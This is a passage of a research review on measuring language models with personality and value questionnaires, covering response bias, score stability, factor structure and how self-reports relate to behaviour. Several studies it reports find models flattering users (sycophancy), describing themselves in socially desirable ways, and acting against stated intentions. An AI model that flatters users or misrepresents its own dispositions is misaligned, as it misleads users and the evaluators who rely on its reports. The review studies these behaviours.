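Prompts that don't mention personality can still change a model's questionnaire scores. In *PTCBENCH*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) told models that they were in a bar or had just lost their job, and then gave them a 60-item Big Five questionnaire. Repeated scores hardly varied when no situation was given, but adding one typically lowered GPT-4o-mini's conscientiousness by about 2 points on a scale with a maximum of 60. The same model inside AutoGen, a framework for building software agents, lost nearly 20 points in several locations. The weights were identical, so the surrounding software must account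 for the difference. On political attitudes, the *AuAu* benchmark found that an authoritarian system prompt moved most models from disagreeing to agreeing with authoritarian statements.

### Socially desirable answers

Language models, like people, tend to answer questionnaires in ways that make them look good. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, gave eight models a 100-item Big Five questionnaire in batches of different sizes, starting a new conversation for each batch. When GPT-4 received one item at a time, its scores were mostly near the middle of the five-point scale. When it received twenty at a time, its neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02 and its other four scores rose by 0.73 to 0.96. The average change was 1.20 human standard deviations, roughly the distance between an average person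 and someone in the top eighth of the population.

The scores probably shift because a larger batch of items makes the purpose of the test obvious. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify a personality survey from five random items more than 90 percent of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking a personality survey had about the same effect as showing it five items, even when it saw only one question, so the shift doesn't depend on the model matching its earlier answers. A habit of agreeing explains at most part of the shift, because rewriting every item as reverse-keyed only reduced it from 1.22 standard deviations to 0.54. Paraphrasing the items made little difference.

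When people show this bias, their answers differ from a truth they could have told. It is less clear what the truth would be for a model. The middling scores from single questions might be closer to the truth, or they might only reflect a lack of context. The experiment shows that the two procedures produce different personality scores, but not which scores are right.

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) tested nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families. Each model played 50 personas with known Big Five profiles, once with instructions to answer honestly and once with instructions to make the best possible impression. On ordinary rating scales, the instructions to impress moved scores on all five traits in the flattering direction in all nine models, and all 45 shifts were statistically significant.

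The team then presented the same 60 statements as 30 pairs. The two statements in a pair described different traits but were about equally desirable, and the model had to say which was more accurate. Only 4 of the 45 shifts remained significant. The scores matched the personas' intended profiles somewhat less closely, although the pairs were at a disadvantage because they yielded half as many answers. The experiment measures how far models can distort their answers when told to, but not how much they distort them under ordinary instructions.

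Training probably contributes to the flattering default. In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) found that instruction-tuned models scored higher on socially desirable traits than their base versions. Values show a similar pattern. According to Ye and colleagues, models avoid claiming less respectable values such as hedonism when asked directly in a questionnaire, but express them in response to indirect prompts. A model trained to be considerate will probably describe itself as considerate, and the description may be accurate.

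### Are the profiles stable?

Tosato, Helbling and colleagues give the most pessimistic answer in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*. They used their PERSIST framework to test 25 open models, ranging from 1 billion to 685 billion parameters, and collected more than 2 million responses. The models took a 44-item Big Five questionnaire and a 27-item Dark Triad questionnaire, usually with all the questions in one conversation. The main experiments ran at temperature 0.

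Merely shuffling the questions into 250 different orders changed the answers. Larger models were steadier, but even those above 400 billion parameters had standard deviations of more than 0.3 on the five-point scale. The other manipulations had mixed effects:

- **Paraphrase.** In the four models with at least 50 billion parameters, using 100 rewordings of each item produced more variation than shuffling alone. In the 19 smaller ones it made no significant difference.
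- **Conversation history.** Keeping earlier questions and answers in view made the four large models more consistent and the small ones much less so.
- **Persona.** A Buddhist monk gave steadier answers than the default assistant, while a persona with schizophrenia gave more variable ones.
- **Reasoning.** Models generally varied more when they reasoned before answering, as their justifications differed from run to run.

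Rewriting the items to suit a language model, such as changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects", did not make the answers less variable.

The standard deviation of 0.3 applies to single questions, and a trait score averages about nine of them. If the errors were independent, the trait score would vary by only about 0.1, which is small next to the differences between people (roughly 0.7 in the norms that Salecha and colleagues used). If a given order pushes many answers the same way, the error will be larger. Tosato and colleagues conclude that current models may lack the foundations for consistent behaviour, but this goes well beyond their data, which consist entirely of questionnaire answers.

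Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026), in *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, reach a much more favourable conclusion. They gave 22 recent models eleven inventories in Russian and describe the profiles as coherent and relatively stable. The Big Five and another general personality inventory gave very similar results from run to run. Scores for anxiety and depression varied most, as they do in people.

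The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Fedorinina and colleagues put the whole questionnaire into one prompt and changed only the temperature, with three runs at each setting. They did not shuffle or reword the items, the changes that caused problems in PERSIST. Seeing all the items at once may also have made the models' answers more consistent. When asked to explain their choices, models often mentioned avoiding contradictions and portraying a balanced person, though these explanations may not reflect how they chose their answers.

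Their measure of stability also exaggerates the contrast between personality and symptoms. It divides the standard deviation by the mean, so a standard deviation of 2 points counts as 4 percent on a scale where the model averages 50, and as 100 percent where it averages 2. Models often score close to zero on depression. The team argues that the variation on these scales is real, but the percentages are not directly comparable.

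A more troubling problem is that studies disagree about the profiles themselves. Fedorinina and colleagues found high neuroticism in almost all models, while Salecha and colleagues and the PERSIST team found low neuroticism, especially in larger models. The studies used different models, questionnaires, prompts and languages, any of which could explain the disagreement. Still, a profile that is perfectly repeatable within one procedure can reverse in another. Eighteen of the 22 models also had raised scores on a lie scale, which measures denial of small faults that nearly everyone has. Raised scores suggest faking in a person, but a model that denies ever gossiping may be answering accurately.

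The wording of a questionnaire can change conclusions about how language affects a model's answers. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared answers to a 62-item political questionnaire in Spanish and English. The difference in GPT-3.5's economic score between the two languages was 2.125 points with the official wording and −0.031 with paraphrased items. One of five models showed a clear shift in the negative direction with the official wording, and four did with the paraphrase.

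Consistent answers across repeated runs do not guarantee stable answers within a conversation. *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026) had models play patients and complete a clinical questionnaire. Over 50 independent runs, 30 percent of the items in a given condition received the same answer every time. Yet in four of five models, scores rose gradually over nine exchanges of neutral conversation. The scores were also too high from the start compared with the published cases. A single test at the start of a conversation would have missed the drift, and repeating that test would not have shown that the scores were too high.

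How well a questionnaire can compare models depends on how large the real differences between them are relative to the noise in their scores. Zierahn and colleagues gave a Big Five inventory to 244 models and found that differences between models accounted for only 3 percent of the variance in scores. When the differences are this small, even modest effects of order or wording can change which model scores as more agreeable.

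### Contamination and the meaning of a self-report

*Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested how much 21 models had learned about four questionnaires, which covered the Big Five traits (44 items), values (40 items), moral foundations and the Dark Triad. Models had to reproduce an item from its number, fill in a missing keyword, name the trait an item measures, state the score for each answer option, and choose the answer that would produce a requested score.

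| Task | Average of 21 models | GPT-5 | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the recalled item to the real one | .31 | .56 | .32 for a generic description of the trait |
| Missing keywords supplied | 39% | 79% | none available |
| Matching items to traits (1 is perfect) | .94 | 1.00 | .20 for guessing on the Big Five |
| Average error in scoring the options | 0.44 | 0.01 | 1.60 for guessing on a five-point scale |
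| Average error in reaching a requested score | 0.45 | 0.10 | 1.73 for guessing on a five-point scale |

Han and colleagues describe this as strong contamination, especially for the Big Five and values questionnaires, but the evidence that models memorised the items is weaker. On average, the recalled items were no closer to the originals than a generic description of the trait. GPT-5 clearly did better, as did some other recent models. The models matched items to traits almost perfectly, but this doesn't require memory, since anyone who knows the word "extraversion" can guess that "is talkative" belongs to it. The ability to score reverse-keyed items may likewise come from understanding the sentences.

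Whether the ability comes from memory or comprehension makes little difference to interpreting a self-report. A model that can tell what each item measures, and which answer gives which score, can produce almost any profile. New wording would remove memorised items but leave this ability intact, which fits Salecha and colleagues' finding that paraphrasing did not reduce the shift towards flattering answers. Han and colleagues gave models explicit targets, so their results don't show that models aim for a particular score when nobody asks them to.

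Psychologists accept self-reports from people partly because people have observed their own behaviour for years. Someone who rates the statement "I keep my things in order" can think of their desk. A model could reach the same rating by drawing on what it has learned about its own behaviour, by working out what a good assistant would say, or by following the persona in the prompt. High reliability doesn't show which route the model took, because it can follow any of them consistently. Without further evidence, it is safest to treat a self-report as the model's description of the character a particular prompt calls for. Behavioural measures are needed to establish whether that description matches the model's conduct.

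## Statistical checks of what the questionnaire scores reflect

A model's answers can be consistent because they follow a trait or because the model favours one end of the scale. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, used reverse-keyed items to distinguish between these two causes. They gave 29 instruments to 56 instruction-tuned models and compared the answers with those of two groups of people. Five of the instruments were the Big Five scales of the IPIP-NEO-300 questionnaire, which 20,993 people had answered. The other 24, which 1,507 people had taken, measured attitudes to risk, some by self-report and some by choices between gambles.

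### Separating trait from response bias

Meyer and colleagues start from an equation for the rating x that a respondent gives to one item:

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the respondent's trait level, b is the respondent's bias towards high or low ratings, and ε is random noise. The keying k is +1 for forward-keyed items and −1 for reverse-keyed items. On a scale from 1 to 5, where m is 3, the expected rating is θ + b on forward-keyed items and 6 − θ + b on reverse-keyed items. A more orderly respondent agrees more with "I keep my things in order" and less with "I leave things lying around", whereas a respondent with a positive bias agrees more with both.

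Over many items the noise largely averages out, which leaves two equations with two unknowns. If F is the mean rating of the forward-keyed items and R the mean rating of the reverse-keyed ones, before any rescoring, the solutions are:

trait = m + (F − R)/2

bias = (F + R)/2 − m

Anna, the orderly respondent in the earlier example, had means of 4.5 and 1.5, so her trait estimate is 4.5 and her bias is zero. Ben agreed with everything, which gives him a trait estimate of 3 and a bias of 1. Suppose a model averages 4.2 on the forward-keyed items and 3.8 on the reverse-keyed ones. Half the difference is 0.2, so the trait estimate is 3 + 0.2 = 3.2. Half the sum is 4.0, so the bias is 4.0 − 3 = 1.0. A researcher who used only the forward-keyed items would have given this model a 4.2 and called it very orderly. With only the reverse-keyed items, the model would have scored 6 − 3.8 = 2.2 and seemed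 rather messy.

To find out whether trait or bias drives the differences between many respondents, Meyer and colleagues correlate F with R across them. If respondents differ only in the trait, those with a high F have a low R, and the correlation ρ is −1. If they differ only in bias, F and R rise together and ρ is +1. When both vary independently, and there are enough items to make noise negligible, the correlation depends on the two variances:

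ρ = (variance of bias − variance of trait) / (variance of bias + variance of trait)

Rearranging this gives the share of the variation between respondents that comes from bias:

bias share = (1 + ρ)/2

A correlation (ρ) of zero means that trait and bias contribute equally. Any remaining noise pulls ρ towards zero, which would make models and people look more alike than they are.

### Models differ mainly in bias

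The panel consisted of 46 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and ten proprietary ones, including versions of Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini available in spring 2026. Each model counted as one respondent and answered every item in a new conversation, with greedy decoding and no persona. The correlations between mean scores on forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items had opposite signs in models and people.

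| Trait | All 56 models | 51 models that varied their answers | 20,993 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | .73 | .63 | −.73 |
| Conscientiousness | .64 | .57 | −.74 |
| Extraversion | .81 | .74 | −.75 |
| Agreeableness | .61 | .55 | −.69 |
| Neuroticism | .68 | .59 | −.82 |

Bias accounts for 81 to 90 percent of the variation between models, depending on the trait, and for 9 to 16 percent of the variation between people. Five models gave the same number to all 300 statements. Without them, the estimated share for models is still roughly 78 to 87 percent.

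Meyer and colleagues do not know what causes the bias towards agreeing or disagreeing. Developers training models to please people by saying yes is not a full explanation, because some models lean towards disagreement. Flattering self-description does not explain the bias either, because a model that presents itself as kind agrees with kind statements and disagrees with unkind ones, and that pattern counts as trait in the equations.

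More capable models are less biased, but the trend is weak among open models. The size of their bias correlated with the logarithm of parameter count at between −.14 and −.25, which was not significant for any trait. Proprietary models were less biased than open ones across all instruments combined, and significantly so on agreeableness and neuroticism. Their bias matched the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness but was about twice as large on openness and extraversion. The comparison with the median person somewhat favours the models, because noise inflates the bias estimates for individual people. Averaging across people cancels this noise, and proprietary models were more biased than the average person throughout.

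The bias share describes differences between models, not the strength of any one model's trait, so a high bias share cannot by itself prove that a trait is absent. If all 56 models were equally and extremely orderly, the trait would contribute nothing to the variation between them, and the bias share would be 100 percent. The models' actual trait estimates clustered near the midpoint of the scale, not at an extreme.

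### High reliability without a trait

Meyer and colleagues call an instrument response-orthogonal to the extent that trait and bias push responses to its items in opposite directions. They measure this by the proportion of reverse-keyed items, so an instrument is fully orthogonal when half its items are reverse-keyed.

The four orderliness statements illustrate how this affects Cronbach's alpha. Suppose that models differ only in bias, and that this makes the raw ratings of any two statements correlate at .60. If all four statements were forward-keyed, alpha would be .86, which most psychologists would call good. If two were reverse-keyed, the scorer would flip their ratings before calculating alpha. The two pairs with the same keying would still correlate at .60, but the four mixed pairs would correlate at −.60. The average correlation would be −.20, and alpha would fall to −2. If the trait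 had produced the correlations instead, alpha would be .86 with either set of statements.

The 29 instruments ranged from entirely forward-keyed to fully balanced. In models, the proportion of reverse-keyed items correlated at −.95 with the average correlation between items. Alpha was between .85 and .96 on instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, but as low as −.52 on balanced ones, where the average correlation was near zero. In people, the relationship was much weaker (−.41), and balanced instruments remained reliable.

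The pattern held in ten variants of the procedure, which differed in whether models saw earlier items, whether the score came from written answers or token probabilities, and whether the answer options were in the usual order. The pattern was also about the same in models above and below 7.5 billion parameters. Removing reverse-keyed items that contained a negation hardly changed the correlations on the Big Five, so difficulty with the word "not" does not explain the pattern.

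These results also help interpret the high reliabilities that Serapio-García and colleagues obtained with the same 300-item questionnaire. The questionnaire's keying is nearly balanced, so a preference for one end of the scale could not have produced those reliabilities. Their persona prompts evidently created differences in content that are mostly absent between the default characters of different models.

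### Bias in gambling tasks

Behavioural tasks have the same problem. When respondents choose between gambles, the riskier option may be A in one question and B in the next. A respondent who likes risk will switch letters to follow it, while one who favours the letter B, or the second position, will look bold in some questions and cautious in others. If B is always the riskier option, researchers cannot tell the two respondents apart. The most negative alpha in the study came from a behavioural task, so observing choices instead of self-descriptions did not remove the bias.

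Meyer and colleagues also scored each model twice, once from the forward-keyed items and once from the reverse-keyed items, on the instruments that had enough of both. The two profiles often differed greatly, so a researcher could make a model appear to have a different character by selecting items. On their index of average bias across instruments, the average person scored .09, proprietary models .23 and open models .48. The models' bias was larger on risk instruments (.51) than on personality instruments (.30). Meyer and colleagues suggest that this is because the training data contain more about personality tests and how people answer them.

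The evidence from gambles is weaker than the evidence from the Big Five. In the Decisions from Description task, the position of the risky option depended on whether the gamble involved gains or losses. A respondent who chose the safe option for gains and the risky option for losses, as most people did in the disease problem, would therefore seem to favour one position. In another task, people saw the options in random order while models saw them in a fixed order.

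### Whether models have dispositions at all

In their abstract, Meyer and colleagues call the profiles artefacts of the instrument and "not properties of the models themselves". This claim is stronger than their results support, because between 10 and 19 percent of the variation on the Big Five still came from the trait. The bias was also stable in direction and size within a questionnaire, though less so between questionnaires and gambling tasks. A consistent tendency to answer "disagree" is a regularity in a model's behaviour, even if it has nothing to do with neuroticism.

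The sample also limits the result. Half of the models in the size comparison had 7.5 billion parameters or fewer, and the ten proprietary models were too few to test separately. As a group, these ten had weaker positive correlations between forward and reverse means than the open models did. Meyer and colleagues tested only instruction-tuned models, only at temperature 0, and only on personality and risk. Their equation leaves out other response habits, such as preferring extreme or middle ratings. They warn against concluding that models lack dispositions, since human questionnaires may be the wrong way to look for them.

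Work on word ratings suggests that models differ in more than bias. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) had ten open models rate up to 107,083 words on 14 scales, such as how exciting, concrete or moral a word is, with five repetitions. They split the variation in ratings into four parts: differences between words that were shared across models, each model's general bias towards high or low numbers, each model's distinctive ratings of particular words, and noise. A model that rates every word as exciting has a general bias, while one that rates "thunder" as more exciting than other models do, and "deadline" as duller, has distinctive ratings of particular words.

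These particular reactions accounted for 16.9 percent of the variation on average, ranging from 4.8 percent for how pleasant a word is to 34.0 percent for how strongly it suggests a gender. A simulation with no such reactions produced less than 0.04 percent. A model's deviations on one scale were also easier to predict from its own deviations on the other 13 than from other models' deviations. So models can differ in stable, content-specific ways that a personality score does not capture. Kriegmair and Wulff have not tested whether these differences predict anything a model does besides rating words.

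### Do the items group as they do in people?

Comparing the means of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items tests for one kind of distortion. Factor analysis is a more general check. If bias dominates, the items should group by keying instead of by trait. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) cites a study by Peereboom and colleagues in which the items grouped by keying.

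Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) ran an early test in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*. They first measured agreement bias on a 50-item Big Five questionnaire, using an index equal to twice the bias estimate above. GPT-4 scored 0.6, higher than 89 percent of about a million people who had taken the questionnaire online, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored about 1.5. They then had each model answer a different, 60-item questionnaire as 100 personas. In people, each item loads mainly on the factor for its own trait, and reverse-keyed items load with the opposite sign. None of the three models' answers reproduced this grouping, and only GPT-4's separated reverse-keyed items from the rest to some extent.

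The table shows how well the five-factor model fitted when each persona's earlier answers stayed in view. The comparative fit index (CFI) should be at least .95, and the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA), which measures misfit, should be at most .06. The human fit values come from the 50-item questionnaire.

| Respondents | Average alpha | CFI | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | .94 | .32 | .39 |
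| GPT-3.5 | .72 | .36 | .10 |
| GPT-4 | .92 | .58 | .12 |
| People | .87 | .71 | .07 |

Llama 2 had a higher alpha than people but by far the worst fit, so anyone who checked only reliability would have trusted the wrong scores. The human data also miss the usual thresholds for fit, so poor fit alone is a weak argument against testing models. However, the human fit became acceptable or nearly so when researchers divided each trait into three subscales and added a factor for the habit of agreeing. When they tried that version on the language models' answers, the calculation never reached a solution.

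Zierahn and colleagues used their 244 models, from 49 families, rather than personas as respondents. They first assessed whether the items of five Big Five inventories were suitable for describing a language model. The original items failed, while items adapted for models could pass. They then gave the best inventory to all the models. Four of the five traits correlated with one another at .92 or more, which makes them practically one score, so suitable wording was evidently not enough to recover the Big Five. The result adds data to the conceptual objections they had raised a few months before.

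Differences between the 244 models made up only 3 percent of all variation in the scores, but a share that small can still include visible differences between profiles. The figure is therefore compatible with *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, in which the models' scores varied widely on every Big Five trait. Such spread is not evidence of a trait, because models that differ only in bias can also score far apart.

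For *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models, one item per prompt, and looked for dimensions common to all the questionnaires. One dimension accounted for 47.1 percent of the variation between models' questionnaire scores, and the next for only 12.0 percent. Models at one end of the first dimension more readily endorsed statements about feelings, bodily sensations and other inner experiences, and less readily endorsed socially desirable statements. A model's scores for empathy, mindfulness and need for certainty may therefore partly reflect whether it describes itself as having an inner life.

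When Plisiecki and colleagues told the models to answer as a typical human, the models disagreed less on some items. A score built from those items correlated at .86 with the common dimension. This supports interpreting the dimension in terms of inner experience, because a model can describe a typical person's feelings without claiming to have any itself. The explanation is still partial, since human ratings of six properties of the items, including inner life and desirability, explained only 22.1 percent of the differences in how strongly items related to the dimension. Closely related models could also score very differently. GPT-5.4 scored 1.42 and GPT-5.4-Pro scored −10.34, on a dimension that ran from −10.34 to 8.05.

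Giving models descriptions of real people does not reliably restore the factor structure of human answers. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, had 37 models answer a 68-item work survey using profiles from 263 Lithuanian employees. Because loadings can look similar by chance, they compared the match between human and simulated loadings with the match after shuffling the items. On a scale of work engagement, 10 of the 37 models did no better than the shuffled items. A statistical model trained on the simulated answers also predicted real employees' answers worse than guessing the average, whereas one trained on human answers explained 28 percent of the variance.

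### A study with good validity coefficients

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychometrics*, judge four older models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 2 and Llama 3) more favourably. Their questionnaire covered product recommendations on Amazon rather than personality, with five items on usefulness, four on ease of use and four on the intention to buy. They collected 500 completed questionnaires from each model and 248 from people.

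GPT-4o's alphas for the three constructs were .96, .92 and .91. The constructs correlated at .53 to .62, low enough to pass a standard test of discriminant validity. Usefulness and ease of use explained 44.3 percent of the variance in GPT-4o's intention-to-buy scores, compared with 59.9 percent in people's. Only Llama 2 failed a check, with an alpha of .41 for intention to buy. Li and colleagues conclude that the models generally met all the validity criteria.

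This design could not have detected response bias. All 13 items are forward-keyed, so a model that tends to choose high numbers produces the same correlations as one with a favourable opinion of Amazon. To obtain varied answers, Li and colleagues picked a first question at random, assigned it a random answer, and then asked the remaining questions in random order with all earlier answers in view. A model that simply continues the pattern will give low ratings throughout if the assigned answer was a 2, and high ratings if it was a 6. Across 500 runs, this would also produce strongly correlated items and a high alpha, even if the model had no opinion of Amazon.

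The discriminant result is harder to dismiss. A uniform lean towards one end of the scale would make items from different constructs correlate as strongly as items from the same construct. In GPT-4o they did not, so the model must have responded to something in the items. But several items are close to paraphrases ("It is easy to understand how to use product recommendations" and "It is easy to learn how to use product recommendations"), so similar wording may have been enough to produce this result. Li and colleagues count the models as matching people because ease of use and usefulness both had positive effects, but ease of use had the larger effect in people (.65 against .22) and the smaller one in GPT-4o (.30 against .46). Reversing half of the items and giving each run a persona instead of a random first answer would be a much better test.

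### How much invariance a comparison needs

*A validity-guided workflow* takes the strict view that comparisons between groups are uninterpretable without measurement invariance in both loadings and ratings. Language models usually fail well before reaching that level. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) compared real respondents with simulated ones. Even a model that required only that the items form the same four factors in both groups fitted unacceptably (CFI = .894, RMSEA = .099), and stricter models fitted worse.

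A defender of the tests can reply that human surveys often fail these checks too. Didenko and colleagues built their value test around a theory that uses an index of "emancipative values", which covers support for freedom of choice and equality. They cite an analysis by Sokolov in which that index lacked invariance across countries. Only one of its components, which covers attitudes to issues such as abortion, was invariant. Social scientists have nevertheless used the index to compare countries for years.

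Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023) defend the practice in *Non-invariance?*, arguing that non-invariance is largely an arithmetical consequence of scales with fixed ends. If one country averages 3 on a five-point item and another averages 4.8, answers in the second country have little room to vary, so the correlations between items change even if everyone understands the questions the same way. They would rather judge an index by whether it relates to other variables as theory predicts.

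In *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, Meuleman and colleagues (2022) reply that this test depends on the assumption it is meant to replace, because comparing such relations across countries already requires comparable scores. They give two examples in which ignoring this problem substantially distorts the conclusions. In *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*, Fischer and colleagues accept that researchers can apply invariance tests too mechanically, but use simulations and survey data to show that a shared bias can produce the expected correlations. Welzel and colleagues stood by their argument in *Against the Mainstream*.

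Even if Welzel and colleagues are right about countries, their defence does not justify the personality scores of language models. Crowding at one end of the scale can weaken the negative correlation between forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, but it is unlikely to turn −.82 into .68, and the models' trait estimates were near the middle of the scale anyway. The defence does support using the tests only to rank models against one another, which does not require scores that are comparable with people's.

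However, a stable bias also produces a stable ranking, which could affect the result that Didenko and colleagues reported. In their test, the option that counts towards the score came second in 129 of the 141 items that an automatic check could classify, and the main run always presented the options in the same order. A model that favours second options would therefore score high on every topic and in every language. A pilot found no substantial effect of order, but Didenko and colleagues did not record its size or which models it included. They plan to repeat the test on some of the models with the options swapped.

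## Comparisons of what models say about themselves with what they do

A questionnaire can pass every statistical check and still not predict what a model will do. To test its predictive validity, researchers correlate models' self-reports with their scores on a behavioural task.

### What to correlate and what to expect

A correlation requires scores that vary, as Cronbach's alpha does. They can vary across models, across one model's prompts and settings, or across tasks. Someone who wants to use a questionnaire to choose between chatbots needs correlations across models. Correlations across prompts and settings show whether a model acts differently when it describes itself differently. Correlations across tasks show whether what a model says about a task is related to how it handles that task.

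*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) takes its baseline from research on people. A broad trait such as extraversion rarely correlates above about .20 with any single behaviour, so it usually explains no more than about 4 percent of the variance in that behaviour. Intentions correlate with behaviour at about .47 if the question concerns the specific behaviour. A model whose Big Five scores fail to predict its play in one card game may therefore be no less consistent than a person. Most studies of this kind also test a few dozen models at most, but a researcher needs nearly 200 independent respondents to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of .20.

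In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten models and 55 people a questionnaire about values, along with scenarios adapted from requests for advice on Reddit. The values that respondents reported corresponded only weakly to those they acted on in the scenarios, both in people (about .4) and in models (about .3). People's decisions varied enormously, but the models' decisions were almost identical, so a values questionnaire could hardly help anyone choose between those ten models.

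### Broad traits and behaviour

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve instruction-tuned models, from a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model took a Big Five questionnaire and one on self-regulation (self-control and the pursuit of goals). It also did four tasks adapted from research on people, which gave five scores because the honesty task had two.

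| Behaviour | What the model does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Risk taking | Decides how many of 32 face-down cards to turn over; good cards earn points, and a bad card costs points and ends the game | Number of cards |
| Stereotyping | Assigns words such as "peace" and "violence" to one of two social groups | Strength of the association |
| Honesty | Answers a factual question, rates its confidence, then rates its confidence in the same answer again | Match between confidence and accuracy; match between the two ratings |
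| Sycophancy | Answers a moral dilemma, then sees it again with a user who favours the opposite answer | How often it switches |

The team ran everything under 27 combinations of system prompt, temperature and repetition. For most pairs of trait and behaviour, research on people predicts a direction, such as agreeable people conforming more. About 24 percent of the associations in models were statistically significant, and only 52 percent of those were in the predicted direction, while guessing would give 50 percent. Among the six large models, higher agreeableness went with more sycophancy, as in people, but among the six small ones it went with less. Qwen3 235B matched the predicted direction 82 percent of the time and was the only model clearly above chance.

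Han and colleagues then gave the models personas. An agreeable persona strongly raised self-reported agreeableness, but its effect on sycophancy was small and depended on the persona's wording. A persona with high self-regulation changed the questionnaire answers but had no reliable effect on the number of cards the models turned over. Serapio-García and colleagues, by contrast, found that personas changed models' social media posts as well as their scores. Personas may affect posts more than card choices because a post can directly display the style a persona calls for.

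The correlations are weaker evidence of a gap than the persona experiment. Within any one model, the 27 combinations differed only in details such as whether the system prompt was empty or described a helpful assistant, so the trait may not have changed enough to show up in behaviour. The personas changed the self-reports a great deal. The card task's prompt also told models to maximise their points and gave the numbers needed to work out a good answer, so a model's choice may reflect its arithmetic as much as its attitude to risk.

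None of the twelve were reasoning models, but reasoning does not seem to close the gap. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) compared models' stated values with the dialogue they wrote for 4,941 scenarios, and found a consistent mismatch even when the models reasoned explicitly about values first.

### Asking about one intended behaviour

If broad traits predict single behaviours poorly in people, the Big Five may be the wrong questionnaire for predicting what a model does. Kocielnik and colleagues, whose team overlaps with that of *The Personality Illusion*, therefore compared it with items based on the Theory of Planned Behaviour. In this theory, which the psychologist Icek Ajzen set out in 1991, the immediate cause of an action is the intention to perform it. That intention depends on the person's attitude to the action, the pressure they feel from other people (the subjective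 norm), and how far they feel able to carry it out (perceived behavioural control).

Items based on the theory specify a target, an action, a context and a time. A researcher studying orderliness would replace "I keep my things in order" with something like "I intend to clear my desk before I leave the office today". The second item should be much better at predicting whether the person clears the desk that day, though it predicts less about their life in general.

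The team tested eleven models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, on risk taking, sycophancy, honesty and implicit bias (the word-assignment task). Each questionnaire on intentions had two versions that described different policies, such as avoiding losses or seeking gains in the card game. Combining the two versions with 27 settings produced about 54 observations for each model and task. The team did not tell the models to be consistent in either the questionnaire or the task. They calculated the correlation within each model and then averaged across models.

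When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, the correlation between answers and behaviour averaged .40 for risk taking, sycophancy and honesty, which is within the range for human intentions and behaviour. Big Five traits predicted behaviour no better than chance. On those three tasks, the best trait had an average correlation of .06 or .07. Across all four tasks, 3 of 88 correlations with Big Five traits were significant, and only one of these was in the expected direction.

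The comparison somewhat favours the intention questionnaires. They presented two policies, so the answers could vary with the policy, and the model got a hint about how to play. Big Five items mention no policy, so the answers could vary only with the settings. The result shows that intention questionnaires work better within a conversation, but not how much of the advantage comes from their being specific.

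Individual models also varied widely around the average. Claude Haiku 4.5 had an average correlation of .75 across the tasks, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was −.53, which means Sonnet's behaviour tended to contradict its stated intentions.

### Priming within a conversation

Answering questions about deferring to others when uncertain may make a model defer more in the task that follows. Psychologists call this priming, in which exposure to one thing makes a related response more likely. The model may also be matching its earlier answers, as it can within a questionnaire. In either case, agreement between its answers and its behaviour is not evidence of a lasting disposition.

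To tell these explanations apart, Kocielnik and colleagues repeated the experiment with the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations, keeping the temperature, random seed and system prompt the same. In the table below, the first two columns of numbers show how well self-report and behaviour agreed. The last two show how consistent each stayed after this change.

| Task | Agreement in one conversation | Agreement across conversations | Consistency of self-report | Consistency of behaviour |
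|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | .67 | .53 | .81 | .45 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 | .59 | −.02 |
| Risk taking | .22 | .12 | .23 | .41 |
| Implicit bias | −.59 | −.66 | .52 | .98 |

Sycophancy provides the clearest evidence that the questionnaire primed the behaviour it was supposed to predict. Models described their intentions in much the same way in both arrangements, but their behaviour changed completely once the questionnaire was out of view. In Qwen3 235B, the two sets of behaviour correlated at −.96, meaning that the model tended to defer least in the conditions where it had previously deferred most. An evaluator who gave the questionnaire and the sycophancy test in a single conversation would have found good agreement between them, but learned almost nothing about how the model treats users who have not given it a questionnaire.

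For honesty, most of the agreement remained. Kocielnik and colleagues still call this result provisional because they could not use one of their checks, as the two policies in the honesty questionnaire (matching confidence to accuracy and keeping confidence stable) are not opposites. The correlations for risk taking were too weak to show a clear change. Only two of the eleven models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a reliably positive correlation across the tasks overall.

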